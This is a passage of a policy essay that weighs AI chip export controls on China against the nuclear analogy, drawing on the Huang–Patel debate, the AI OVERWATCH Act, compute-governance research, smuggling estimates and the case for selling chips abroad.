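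Huang later accused Patel of arguing from extremes, as though giving China any compute would mean losing everything. Patel denied this, saying that there was no key threshold and that "any marginal compute is helpful" because more compute trains a better model. Huang asked him to admit that any marginal sale also helped the American technology industry. Patel refused and gave the most careful version of his view: compute "is not a nuclear weapon, but it enables a weapon of a kind". Huang replied that, by that logic, the same could be said of microprocessors, memory chips and electricity.

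Huang's reply exposes a real weakness, much as Horowitz and Kahn's remark about physics doctorates did. The fact that a product enables a weapon can't be a sufficient reason to ban its sale, because a government that withheld everything that enables weapons would have to end all trade.

It can still be one reason among several. A government deciding whether to restrict something can ask how much it would add to a rival's military power, whether the rival could get it elsewhere, and what harm the restriction would do. Electricity is a poor candidate for export control on all three counts. It contributes to everything rather than to weapons in particular, China generates its own, and cutting it off would shut hospitals. Advanced AI chips are a much better candidate on the first count, since a country needs large numbers of them to train and run the strongest models. Whether China could replace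 them is disputed. Patel also pointed out that the United States already restricts the technology for making the most advanced memory chips, one of Huang's own examples. Huang answered that American firms sell a lot of ordinary memory and processors to China and were right to do so. Both statements can be true, because export controls often restrict the higher-performing products in a family and allow the rest.

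Huang does not really treat AI chips like electricity either. He told Patel that the United States should get the best and newest technology first and always have the most of it. This makes sense only if having more and better chips than China is an advantage, in which case selling China good chips gives some of that advantage away. When Patel asked him to acknowledge this potential downside, Huang replied that if the United States didn't sell, China would build its own chip industry and its models would suit Chinese chips best. That may turn out to be the greater harm, but selling would still give away some of the American advantage.

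Patel's own claim that "any marginal compute is helpful" is true if "marginal" means "additional", but it applies even to a single laptop. The size of the gain matters, and it can be roughly estimated from the January rule's cap. The cap would have let China buy nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, which Khawam puts at about twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. Those imports would have roughly tripled China's new supply for the year, leaving aside chips that arrived by other routes.

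The actual gain from the decision seems to have been much smaller. Beijing told its technology companies to pause their orders and later approved some purchases with conditions. By December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s to China, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

The value of withholding chips also depends on what Americans do with the delay. Maintainers were slow to fix the flaws that Mythos Preview had found, so a lead of a few weeks over China would not have protected much, but a lead of a year might have.

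The nuclear comparison misleads most here. Horowitz and Kahn's contrast between a first bomb and gradual gains in AI also applies to chips, so the sensible questions are how far each sale moves China forward and for how long. Amodei is still right that selling a rival something that adds to its military power is a serious matter, even if it has civilian uses, but people accepted that about many goods long before AI.

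### A billion owners

About a billion people own Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that AI systems run on. Huang also said at Stanford that he recommended them to his family but atomic bombs to nobody, as Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons* reported.

This refutes the analogy's literal suggestion that a GPU is like a bomb, but it doesn't answer the objection to the sales. Most of those billion people own a graphics card for games or design work, while the dispute is about data-centre chips that companies buy by the thousand. Similarly, the fact that many homes have a smoke detector containing a tiny amount of radioactive americium doesn't justify exporting plutonium.

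Huang's point does show that Amodei's joke leaves out the chips' beneficial uses. The same chips that could train a dangerous model can also help to find drugs or run a factory, so refusing to sell them blocks useful work in a way that refusing to sell warheads does not. Huang complained that anyone who starts from the atomic bomb "can't finish the rest of the thoughts", and he is partly right, because the comparison obscures this loss.

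Huang has also said that the Chinese military would avoid American AI technology, just as the Pentagon avoids China's. However, Tom's Hardware notes that some Chinese universities with close ties to the arms industry had bought servers containing Nvidia's older A100 chips. These purchases make it hard to rely on Chinese caution as a safeguard, although they do not show what the military uses.

### A former arms-control official's view

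Bonnie Jenkins, a former US under secretary of state for arms control and international security, reached much the same conclusion as Amodei without relying on the nuclear analogy. In *Selling Our Way to National Insecurity*, published on 25 November, Jenkins (2026) places chips within a long tradition of controls on items ranging from weapons of mass destruction to ordinary military equipment. These controls exist to balance companies' interests against security, human rights and regional stability.

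As under secretary, Jenkins often heard from companies that the arms-export rules made their lives "a living hell". The government accepted that the rules cost them business and loosened some where it could. On this view, export controls normally reduce revenue, and officials have to weigh that loss in each case. Jenkins thinks the Trump administration failed to do so. The administration was building data centres at record pace to stay ahead of China while allowing the sale of chips that would help China catch up. Jenkins adds that export controls work best when other suppliers adopt similar ones, and warns that allies will be less willing to do so if the United States treats its own as optional.

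Jenkins's account is a better guide to the decision than Amodei's or Huang's slogans because it allows for both the harm and the cost. But Jenkins is less careful in describing what the administration did. Jenkins writes that officials "simply ignored" the existing regulations, but the Commerce Department had replaced the relevant one with a published rule that included a cap and conditions, though many analysts thought it too weak. Jenkins also doesn't estimate how much the chips would add to China's military power, and the balance between harm and cost largely depends on that.

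### The AI OVERWATCH Act

A more practical version of the comparison appeared in Congress in December 2025, when Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act. The bill would give Congress oversight of chip sales to adversaries "just as it does with arms sales", Mast said in the committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America’s Technological Dominance* (2025). It is modeled on the Arms Export Control Act, under which Congress has reviewed major sales of conventional weapons since 1976.

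The version the committee considered in January 2026 sorts chips by performance. One measure is how much calculation a chip can do, in total and relative to its size. Another is memory bandwidth, which is how fast data moves between the chip and its memory.

The Commerce Department would have to notify the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee at least 30 days before approving a licence to export H200-class chips to China, Russia, North Korea, Iran, Cuba or certain other countries. During the summer recess, the notice period would be at least 60 days. Congress could block the sale in that time by passing a joint resolution of disapproval, which needs a majority in both houses and the president's signature. A president who wants the sale would veto it, and Congress would then need two-thirds of each house to override the veto.

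The January version skips the review for chips above a higher threshold, such as Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell generation, and requires the Commerce Department to refuse them. The department must also refuse any chip that first went on sale after 1 January 2026 and is as powerful as the H200 class. Nvidia had earlier designed a chip, the H20, to fall just below an export limit, and the drafters wanted to prevent a repeat. These thresholds are a sensible answer to Huang's point about a billion owners, since they let the government leave most people's graphics cards alone.

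The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 21 January by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present. The vote came the day after Amodei's remark in Davos, but the bill was already a month old. The committee's reasons resemble Patel's fallback more than Amodei's slogan. Its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026) calls the chips "dual-use", meaning they have both civilian and military uses, and says the bill would keep "weapon-enabling AI" from hostile armed forces.

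Sacks opposed the bill. When someone on social media described it as an assault on the president's authority, Sacks reposted the message with the word "Correct". Khawam argues that this is a weak constitutional objection, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign trade, and presidents control exports under laws that Congress passed. It is still a fair enough description of the bill, since the sponsors did want to limit what the president could sell.

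### Arms-sale review and ordinary export licences

The bill would move the rules for chips partway from those for sensitive commercial goods towards those for arms. The table compares the three procedures, using the January version of the bill for H200-class chips.

| | Ordinary chip licence | Major arms sale | H200-class chip under the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department in charge | Commerce | State | Commerce |
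| Formal notice to Congress | None for each licence | 30 days, or 15 for NATO members and other allies | 30 days, or 60 in the summer recess |
| How Congress can stop it | Pass a new law | Joint resolution of disapproval | Joint resolution of disapproval |
| Customary talks beforehand | None | Usually 20 to 40 days | None so far |

Under ordinary licensing, the executive decides each case and can also change the policy. It moved the H200 from presumed refusal to case-by-case approval without a vote in Congress. The arms-sale procedure requires the government to announce the sales it intends to make and gives opponents time to object, but it rarely has any further formal effect. Members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions of disapproval since the 1970s, and none has ultimately blocked a sale.

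Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, explains that Congress's real influence over an arms sale comes before the formal notice, when the State Department by custom tells the relevant committees about its plans. Staff ask for classified briefings, and a committee's chair or most senior opposition member can place a "hold", which the department usually respects while the two sides negotiate. A hold has no legal force, and in February 2025 the Trump administration overrode one and went ahead with $8 billion of arms sales to Israel. No such custom exists for chip exports, and Khawam doubts that one would develop under an administration that opposes the bill's purpose.

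Chip sales are also harder to review than missile sales, because thirty days gives congressional staff little time to work out who will be using a data centre two years later. In a missile sale, reviewers know that the buyer is a military and roughly what it will do with the missiles. The likely buyers of H200s are technology companies such as Tencent, which runs ordinary consumer services but which the US Defense Department lists as a Chinese military company. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, whom Khawam cites, warned that buyers could redirect the chips once they were inside China.

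Although Amodei compared selling chips to selling nuclear weapons, the review procedure comes from the law on conventional arms, which was the better choice. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the United States to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, so Congress had no procedure for reviewing such sales to copy. The outright ban on the best chips is closer to the nuclear rule, but it also has non-nuclear precedents. Congress already bans arms exports to state sponsors of terrorism unless the president waives the ban. After a dispute over technology reaching China, it also reclassified commercial satellites as defence articles in its defence act for 1999. An AI chip is probably more like a satellite than a warhead, because both chips and satellites are commercial products that can also strengthen an army.

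### The defence bill of December 2026

The bill had little chance of passing on its own because the White House opposed it, so its supporters attached it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defence policy. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported that Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, got it into the Senate's version in July. This did not guarantee that it would become law. The GAIN AI Act had passed the Senate in 2025 but was dropped from the final defence bill after lobbying by Nvidia and the White House.

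A scandal then built more support for the restrictions than any analogy had. Huang briefly resigned in November after reports of a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, an Nvidia partner that US officials suspect of helping China obtain restricted chips. Officials also suspect the former executive of spying for China, which Beijing denies. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a "developing consensus" on limiting chip exports, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt* (2026).

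Huang was back as chief executive when he testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, and he faced hostile senators from both parties. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said of chips going to China that the "door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, said that no American she had met, in either party, wanted the Chinese military to use American AI against the United States. Scott's opening statement was about winning a race and companies' loyalty to their country, and did not mention nuclear weapons. Huang conceded that smugglers were getting Nvidia's chips into China but said the company had obeyed the export rules. The committee also authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he failed to appear on 17 December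 (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

Scott had agreed shortly before the hearing to include the chip measures in the defence bill, and a senior House Republican released the bill's text on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the bill would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips and ban sales of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. For other advanced chips, Congress would have 30 days to block a licence. The ban's time limit partly answers Khawam's objection that permanent bans tend to outlast the reasons for them.

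The House had not yet voted when the text came out, but it could do so within days. Congress has passed a defence authorisation act every year for more than half a century, and Trump could not veto the chip measures without vetoing the whole act.

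## AI chips compared with enriched uranium

Patel changed the argument by comparing chips with enriched uranium instead of warheads. The new version requires only that the most dangerous AI models, like bombs, have an essential ingredient that a few governments can withhold, so people can accept it without thinking that a chip is a weapon. Whoever controls the ingredient controls who gets the product. Such an ingredient is usually called an excludable input.

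Huang's best reply was that the Chinese can make chips themselves. Withholding an ingredient does little if the other side can produce it. But several countries have also enriched their own uranium, so the comparison depends on how hard chips and enriched uranium are to make, how much of each a country needs, and whether either of these changes over time.

### Why a bomb depends on its material

Enrichment is the main barrier to making weapons uranium, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. A plant has to separate uranium-235 from uranium-238 by weight, and their weights differ by little more than 1 percent. Modern plants turn the uranium into a gas and spin it in centrifuges. A single centrifuge raises the share of uranium-235 only slightly, so the plant passes the gas through a long series of them. Even a plant that captured every atom of uranium-235 would need about 3.5 tonnes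 of natural uranium to collect 25 kilograms of it. The work usually takes years and requires an industrial site that is hard to hide and specialised parts that exporters can refuse to supply.

The IAEA judges missing nuclear material against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which it cannot rule out that somebody could make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacturing. Since 1980, the agency has used values of 25 kilograms for uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium and 8 kilograms for plutonium.

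The IAEA's significant quantities have lasted partly because changing them would be expensive. The US Department of Energy makes different assumptions about the adversary and uses a figure of 4 kilograms for plutonium. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's “Significant Quantity”*, points out that if the IAEA adopted that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is already short of money. Some critics want a much larger reduction. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats a proposal to cut the quantities by a factor of about eight, to roughly 3 kilograms of uranium-235 and 1 kilogram of plutonium.

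If the critics are right, the official figures for the uranium needed in a bomb have always been too high and need correcting only once. The computing needed for an AI model falls by two-thirds every year, on a fairly cautious estimate, so a figure for it would need correcting repeatedly.

### The case for governing compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that chips are the part of AI that governments can most easily control. "Compute governance" is its term for using AI hardware to find out who is building advanced systems, influence who can build them, and enforce rules.

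AI has three main technical ingredients: data, algorithms and compute. Once somebody publishes a dataset or an algorithm, anyone can copy it for almost nothing. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Compute comes from chips, which are physical objects, so officials can count them and measure their speed, and whoever holds them can disconnect an unwanted user. While one company is using a chip's full capacity, nobody else can use it.

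The best AI chips are easier to control than nuclear equipment in one respect, because very few companies can make them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses these machines to manufacture most of the world's advanced AI chips, and Nvidia had more than 90 percent of the market for designing data-centre GPUs when Sastry and colleagues wrote. Nuclear exporters jointly control a list of items with both civil and military uses, and each of those items has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

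Nvidia, however, is the weakest of the three choke points. Patel noted that two of the three leading families of models, Claude and Gemini, were trained on Google's own chips. A government that wants to withhold compute therefore has to control the factories and the machines inside them, not just one designer's products.

Sastry and colleagues' appendix on uranium also improves on Patel's version of the analogy. A chip does the processing and is not used up, so it is more like a centrifuge than like uranium. A data centre corresponds to an enrichment plant, and the trained model to the enriched uranium. The distinction matters because a nuclear inspector can watch both the plant and what comes out of it, whereas a model leaves the data centre as a file, which is harder to monitor.

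Sastry and colleagues concede other weaknesses. Chips are not radioactive, so radiation detectors at borders cannot pick them up. A capable model has many uses, so an inspector would find its purpose harder to guess than that of highly enriched uranium. Denying a country chips gives it a reason to build its own supply chain, and some dangerous models, particularly specialised ones trained on biological data, may need little compute.

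In their AI Frontiers essay, Horowitz and Kahn reject even the careful version of the comparison. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control an input that nobody else can get without them. They say AI has no such input, because smugglers move chips, Chinese firms are learning to make them, and better algorithms reduce the need for them.

These are all real problems, but Horowitz and Kahn make uranium sound more excludable than it is. They attribute its scarcity to "finite, geographically concentrated raw materials". Uranium ore is found in many countries, and neither highly enriched uranium nor usable amounts of plutonium can be mined. The capacity to make them is scarce, but Pakistan and North Korea both acquired it. Excludability therefore depends on how much cost and delay a control imposes, for uranium as well as for chips.

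### The chips needed for one training run

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, used a threshold of 10^26 operations for some of its rules. A training run of that size would take about 29,000 of Nvidia's H100s, the standard AI chip of that period, running for 100 days. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so this estimate assumes 40 percent of that rate, or 4 × 10^14. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, each chip would perform about 3.5 × 10^21 operations. At the $5.60 an hour that Sastry and colleagues assumed for renting an H100, the run would cost about $390 million.

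That is out of reach for a terrorist group or a university. But developers keep finding ways to achieve the same ability with less computing power, and estimates of the pace vary enormously.

The research group Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, estimated in an older paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, that the training compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, or falls by a factor of nearly three each year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also finds a factor of about three, but for the cost of running models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) estimates that the training compute needed falls by a factor of several each year, and possibly ten or more. It attributes much of the gain to better training data, and cautions that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a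 factor of ten.

The highest figure, about 60, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a paper from the AI safety non-profit MIRI. For each level of ability on an index of model performance, the paper measures how quickly the smallest amount of training compute used to reach that level fell.

The table applies three of these rates to the same run, using the same H100 chips for 100 days.

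| Years later | Compute falls 3 times a year | 10 times a year | 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,000 chips | 29,000 chips | 29,000 chips |
| 1 | 9,600 | 2,900 | 480 |
| 2 | 3,200 | 290 | 8 |
| 3 | 1,100 | 29 | less than 1 |

The last figure is absurd, so there is good reason to doubt that a rate of 60 could continue for three years. But even at the slowest rate, a project that now needs one of the world's larger data centres would need only about as many chips in three years as a mid-sized company could rent. Better hardware reduces the count further. Epoch's production estimates imply that the average Nvidia chip made in 2026 has about as much computing power as four H100s, so the count in the first row would already be closer to 7,400.

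All these numbers are for a fixed level of ability. The leading developers use the same improvements, along with more chips, to train better models. Chips therefore stay scarce for anyone who wants the best model, but they matter less and less for anyone who is satisfied with a model as good as last year's best.

Whether the uranium comparison holds therefore depends on the danger. If the fear is that a small group will get a model good enough to help it make a pathogen, the relevant level of ability is fixed, and a limit on chips will eventually stop working. If the fear is that China's armed forces will have better AI than America's, a gap in chips can matter for as long as it lasts. Uranium controls concern a fixed threshold, so the comparison fits worst in arguments about terrorists and rogue states, where people are most likely to use it.

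### Can China "gang up" older chips?

Huang told Patel that if the Chinese lacked the newest chips, "they just gang up more chips, even if they're 7nm". Seven-nanometre (7nm) chips come from a generation of manufacturing that TSMC moved past years ago. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, can make them without ASML's best machines. Older chips use more electricity for the same work, but China has plenty of electricity. Patel replied that China also had to manufacture enough chips, and that its chips had slower memory.

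Huang is right that the method works. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, sells a system called CloudMatrix that links 384 of its chips. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, each chip has a third of the performance of an Nvidia Blackwell, but the system has five times as many chips as Nvidia's equivalent and nearly twice the total computing power.

Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Under the assumptions above, it could complete the 10^26 run in about 36 days. If that run were the counterpart of 25 kilograms of uranium, China would have reached a significant quantity some time ago.

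There is less evidence that Chinese developers do their heaviest training on Chinese chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek optimised its V4 model, released in April 2026, for Huawei's hardware, and Reuters reported that Huawei chips were used for some of the training. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Cunningham cautions that "training" covers several stages, the first by far the most expensive, and that Huawei did not specify which stage its chips were used for.

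Patel has the better argument on total supply. Huang said Huawei had shipped "millions" of chips in its record year. Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (updated in September 2026) estimates that Huawei made 800,000 in 2025 and would make 1.5 million in 2026. Huawei's chips are weaker than H100s, so the 2026 total equals about 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's output for the year equals about 23 million.

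Huang also said that China had plenty of both logic, the part of a chip that calculates, and memory. He seems to be right about logic. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that SMIC's advanced factories could produce tens of millions of Huawei's processor dies a year if they made nothing else. But memory limits production, because AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is made by stacking memory chips, and China is only beginning to produce it in volume. Epoch estimates that about a third of Huawei's 2026 chips depend on foreign memory that the company had stockpiled or smuggled. If Huawei could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's until 2028.

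Huang argued elsewhere in the interview that no bottleneck in the chip industry lasts more than two or three years, because suppliers expand when they see demand. That may be true for companies that can buy from ASML. Epoch does not expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030, and it expects Huawei's chips to stay three or four years behind Nvidia's until at least then.

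Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022 about 72 percent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China made itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. Both figures for China are far too high to fit Huang's claim that the United States has 100 times as much compute as anywhere else.

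The production estimates also bear on the dispute over H200 sales. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warned that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. The January rule would have allowed far fewer, up to one million according to the Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). A million H200s would have roughly doubled China's new supply for the year under Epoch's later estimate of Huawei's output, or tripled it under Khawam's lower forecast of Chinese production.

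China can make substitutes for the restricted chips, but not yet enough of them. This shortage is a better argument for chip controls than a similar one would be for uranium controls. A country that can enrich a little uranium can keep going until it has enough for a bomb, but there is no equivalent point at which a country has enough compute.

### Smuggling

Chips are small and valuable, and they look like other electronics. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total compute.

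Epoch estimated this figure in two ways. It added up the chips that indictments and news investigations describe as diverted or missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. It also estimated the size of the resale market inside China from the number of sellers and how much each one sold. The two methods gave roughly 530,000 and 700,000. The 90 percent range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mostly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected, though Epoch's central guess is a quarter.

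A few large cases account for most of the known chips. Prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, though the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth in China. Megaspeed, a cloud provider based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia later found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. A broker's $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company was so large that Nvidia sent staff to check that the customer had installed the equipment properly.

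A mismatch in trade records may be another sign of chip smuggling. Over 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so importers there have little reason to hide them.

Horowitz and Kahn cite smuggling as evidence that chips are not excludable. The 660,000 smuggled chips would be enough for more than 20 of the example runs at once, but they are only about 3 percent of the world's stock, and smuggled chips can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. If 3 percent of the world's highly enriched uranium disappeared, non-proliferation would have failed, since a tiny part of it would be enough for a bomb. Chip controls can miss that share of chips and still leave China well behind. However, they cannot keep a few thousand chips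 from a determined buyer, and in a few years that may be enough for a model as capable as today's best.

### What outsiders can see

A large data centre is hard to hide. Epoch estimated the capacity of the Horinger site partly from satellite images and a model of its cooling equipment, and put the power supply for its computers at 170 megawatts. At the same ratio of power to computing, the 29,000-chip run would draw about 60 megawatts. Three years later, at the slowest rate of improvement in the table, a run of equal ability would draw little more than 2 megawatts. The same improvement that makes chips harder to control would therefore also make them much harder to detect by satellite.

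Even the present totals are uncertain. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat their figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds because China discloses so little. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot tell how China is using its compute without better information, which it could get by, for example, requiring sellers to identify their customers. It also expresses hope that the government has a credible secret estimate.

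The size of a building also doesn't show what the chips inside are doing. They could be training a model that finds software flaws or one that recommends videos. Nuclear inspectors can measure enrichment and detect nuclear material by its radiation, but even they have missed some nuclear activity. In the 1990s the IAEA found out that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme and that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium.

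### Ageing and copying

A leak does less lasting damage to chip controls than to uranium controls, because chips lose their relative value quickly. Highly enriched uranium barely changes over a human lifetime, so a stockpile from the 1960s could still fuel a bomb, and any leak is more or less permanent. The H100 chip went on sale in 2022, and four years later the average new Nvidia chip could do about four times as much computation. A country that smuggled in a large batch of chips in 2024 has to keep smuggling to maintain its position, which gives officials more chances to catch it.

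But old chips keep working, and the efficiency gains apply to them too. The models that a warehouse of H100s can train keep getting better, even though the warehouse falls further behind the best new data centre every year. Huang similarly told Patel that the models of the day had largely come from chips of the H100's generation.

The comparison fails most seriously on copying. If a thief takes 25 kilograms of uranium, the owner no longer has it, and making more means enriching more. But once a model's weights are public, anybody can skip the training run, which used 29,000 chips and cost $390 million. Sastry and colleagues find no obvious nuclear parallel to this. People who learned a good deal about how bombs work often still lacked the material to build one, whereas public weights provide the equivalent of both the design and the material.

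In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model close to the best American ones, and promised to publish its weights. By then the best open-weight models were only months behind the closed ones. Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* quotes Huang's argument that Anthropic might as well offer Mythos to everyone, since "open models are available anyhow". OpenAI and Anthropic accuse Chinese companies of having copied abilities from their models, which developers can do by training a new model on an existing one's answers. If some Chinese models caught up this way, American chips that never left the United States contributed to their progress.

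Horowitz and Kahn predicted that if open models are good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies, a government will have less need to hoard restricted chips, so denying it chips will achieve less.

Chips still matter after an open model is released, because running it requires them. Patel's remark that a million automated hackers are more dangerous than a thousand applies to open models too. A gang with a few dozen chips can run a few copies of a leading model, but a government that wants to attack every American company at once needs far more chips. Limiting the supply of chips therefore limits how much harm attackers can do, although it doesn't limit who can attempt an attack.

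### What the time is for

Sastry and colleagues accept much of this, and suggest that compute governance may affect when people get a capability but not whether they do. Horowitz and Kahn also concede that export controls give a country "a window of time before competitors catch up". On this view, a control can succeed by buying time even though it will eventually fail, and the two sides are closer than the titles of their papers suggest.

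The efficiency estimates give a rough idea of how long the window is. Patel cited estimates that China could produce about a tenth as much computing power as the United States. To match a model trained with all of America's compute, China would need a tenfold gain in efficiency. That would take about two years if efficiency triples each year, one year if it improves tenfold each year, and seven months at MIRI's rate. The window would be shorter if China's supply grows or if developers publish their weights, and longer if American labs keep their methods secret.

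Horowitz and Kahn list mostly competitive uses for this time, such as extending the lead or winning customers. Sastry and colleagues want governments to use it to prepare for when dangerous abilities are widely available. They propose using the most powerful compute, while it is still scarce and easy to govern, to build defences against what people will later be able to do with ordinary hardware.

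The clearest example is software repair. Once maintainers fixed a flaw that Mythos Preview had found, a later attacker with a similar model could not use it. But maintainers were overloaded, which slowed the repairs, and export controls do nothing about that. A government that restricts chips without funding repairs wastes the time that the restrictions provide.

### Why so few countries built the bomb

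Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the funder Longview Philanthropy, argues in a 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk that the main reason only nine countries have nuclear weapons is that most of the countries that could have built them weighed the benefits and drawbacks and decided not to. People who compare chips with uranium often assume that the reason is controls on uranium.

Few people expected nuclear weapons to spread so little. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons capabilities by the 1970s. His defense secretary, Robert McNamara, had named eight likely candidates: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Half of them never built a bomb, and South Africa dismantled the six it had made. After India's test in 1974, the CIA listed ten more countries with the potential and the motive to build nuclear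 weapons. Since then, only Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa have built their first.

According to Robichaud, the forecasters went wrong by assuming that the obstacles were technical and that any country able to build a bomb would do so. About two dozen countries have kept some ability to build one as a hedge. Many held back because an alliance protected them. The United States promised to defend allies that gave up nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union suppressed its allies' nuclear ambitions. Sanctions and the threat of air strikes deterred others. Over time, the bomb also lost some of its prestige as countries came to share a norm that respectable states did without it.

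Export controls helped slow the spread of nuclear weapons. After India's 1974 nuclear test, supplier countries agreed on a list of items they would export only under IAEA safeguards, and the extra cost, delay and risk deterred some governments. But a government that was determined enough could still build nuclear weapons, as Pakistan and North Korea did. Like controls on AI chips, nuclear supply controls mostly caused delay, and they worked as well as they did because most governments lost interest in the meantime.

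That is hard to imagine with AI. A country that gave up the bomb lost a weapon it hoped never to use and kept the right to nuclear power, whereas giving up advanced AI would mean losing a tool that its companies, hospitals and armed forces all want. Demand for chips is therefore likely to grow while the controls are in place. The closest equivalent to an American security guarantee would be reliable access to someone else's chips and models, which might give a country less reason to build its own.

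## Reactor exports, market share and technical standards

Starting in the 1950s, the United States helped other countries acquire nuclear reactors, partly so that they would rely on American suppliers and accept American conditions. People who want to sell AI chips abroad make much the same argument today, though they seldom cite the reactor program.

Chips are economically much closer to reactors than to bombs. They have millions of civilian buyers, whereas only governments buy warheads and no civilian products depend on them. Programmers learn one chipmaker's tools and write software with them, which makes that company's next chip more attractive, and its technical standards spread as it sells more chips. A supplier that refuses to sell therefore loses future demand and influence over standards as well as immediate revenue.

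### The case for selling

Jensen Huang likes to describe AI as a "five-layer cake". In *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025), the transcript of an event at CSIS, a Washington think tank, he lists the layers as energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. Infrastructure includes data centres and the software between chips and models. People usually call these layers together the tech stack. Huang thought the United States was generations ahead in chips and perhaps six months ahead in the best models, but behind China in energy, speed of construction and open models.

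On this view, a country can win one layer and lose the others. Huang asked Patel why the chip layer should lose a whole market to benefit the model layer.

Huang's case for the chip layer depends on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. Developers want their code to run on as many machines as possible, so they write for CUDA first. This gives buyers a reason to choose Nvidia, which attracts more developers. Huang says half the world's AI developers are in China and wants to keep them using CUDA. Chinese companies also publish many of the best open models. If they build these on Nvidia chips, the models will run best on Nvidia chips when someone in India or Africa downloads them. Huawei gets that advantage if the companies build for its chips instead. Huang told Patel that it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek came out on Huawei first.

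Huang bases his warning on Huawei. In his account at CSIS, other countries' policies isolated the company in China, where it had a billion phone users to itself. It grew large by serving them, then exported its 5G networks to the countries in Belt and Road, China's programme of foreign infrastructure projects. Huang expects Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia to do the same with AI, building a complete stack of their own and then selling it abroad.

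Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who worked under David Sacks, made a related argument in September 2025, saying that selling China older Nvidia chips slows Huawei's progress by taking revenue from it, according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). Axios noted an inconsistency, since if money helps chip companies advance, the government should not be taking a cut of Nvidia's Chinese sales.

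A bigger problem is that a shortage of memory has limited Huawei's output more than a shortage of customers has. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, an Nvidia sale takes little business from it and gives China more chips. The argument would get stronger once Huawei had chips to spare. Expected demand may already matter, though, because it affects how many factories Huawei's suppliers build.

### The American export programme

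Much of this reasoning is already US policy, though mainly for countries other than China. In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025). It told the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose complete packages for foreign buyers, covering chips, cloud services, models, security and applications. Government agencies can support the chosen packages with loans, loan guarantees, equity investments and political risk insurance. The order's stated aims include reducing other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries and getting American standards and governance models adopted worldwide.

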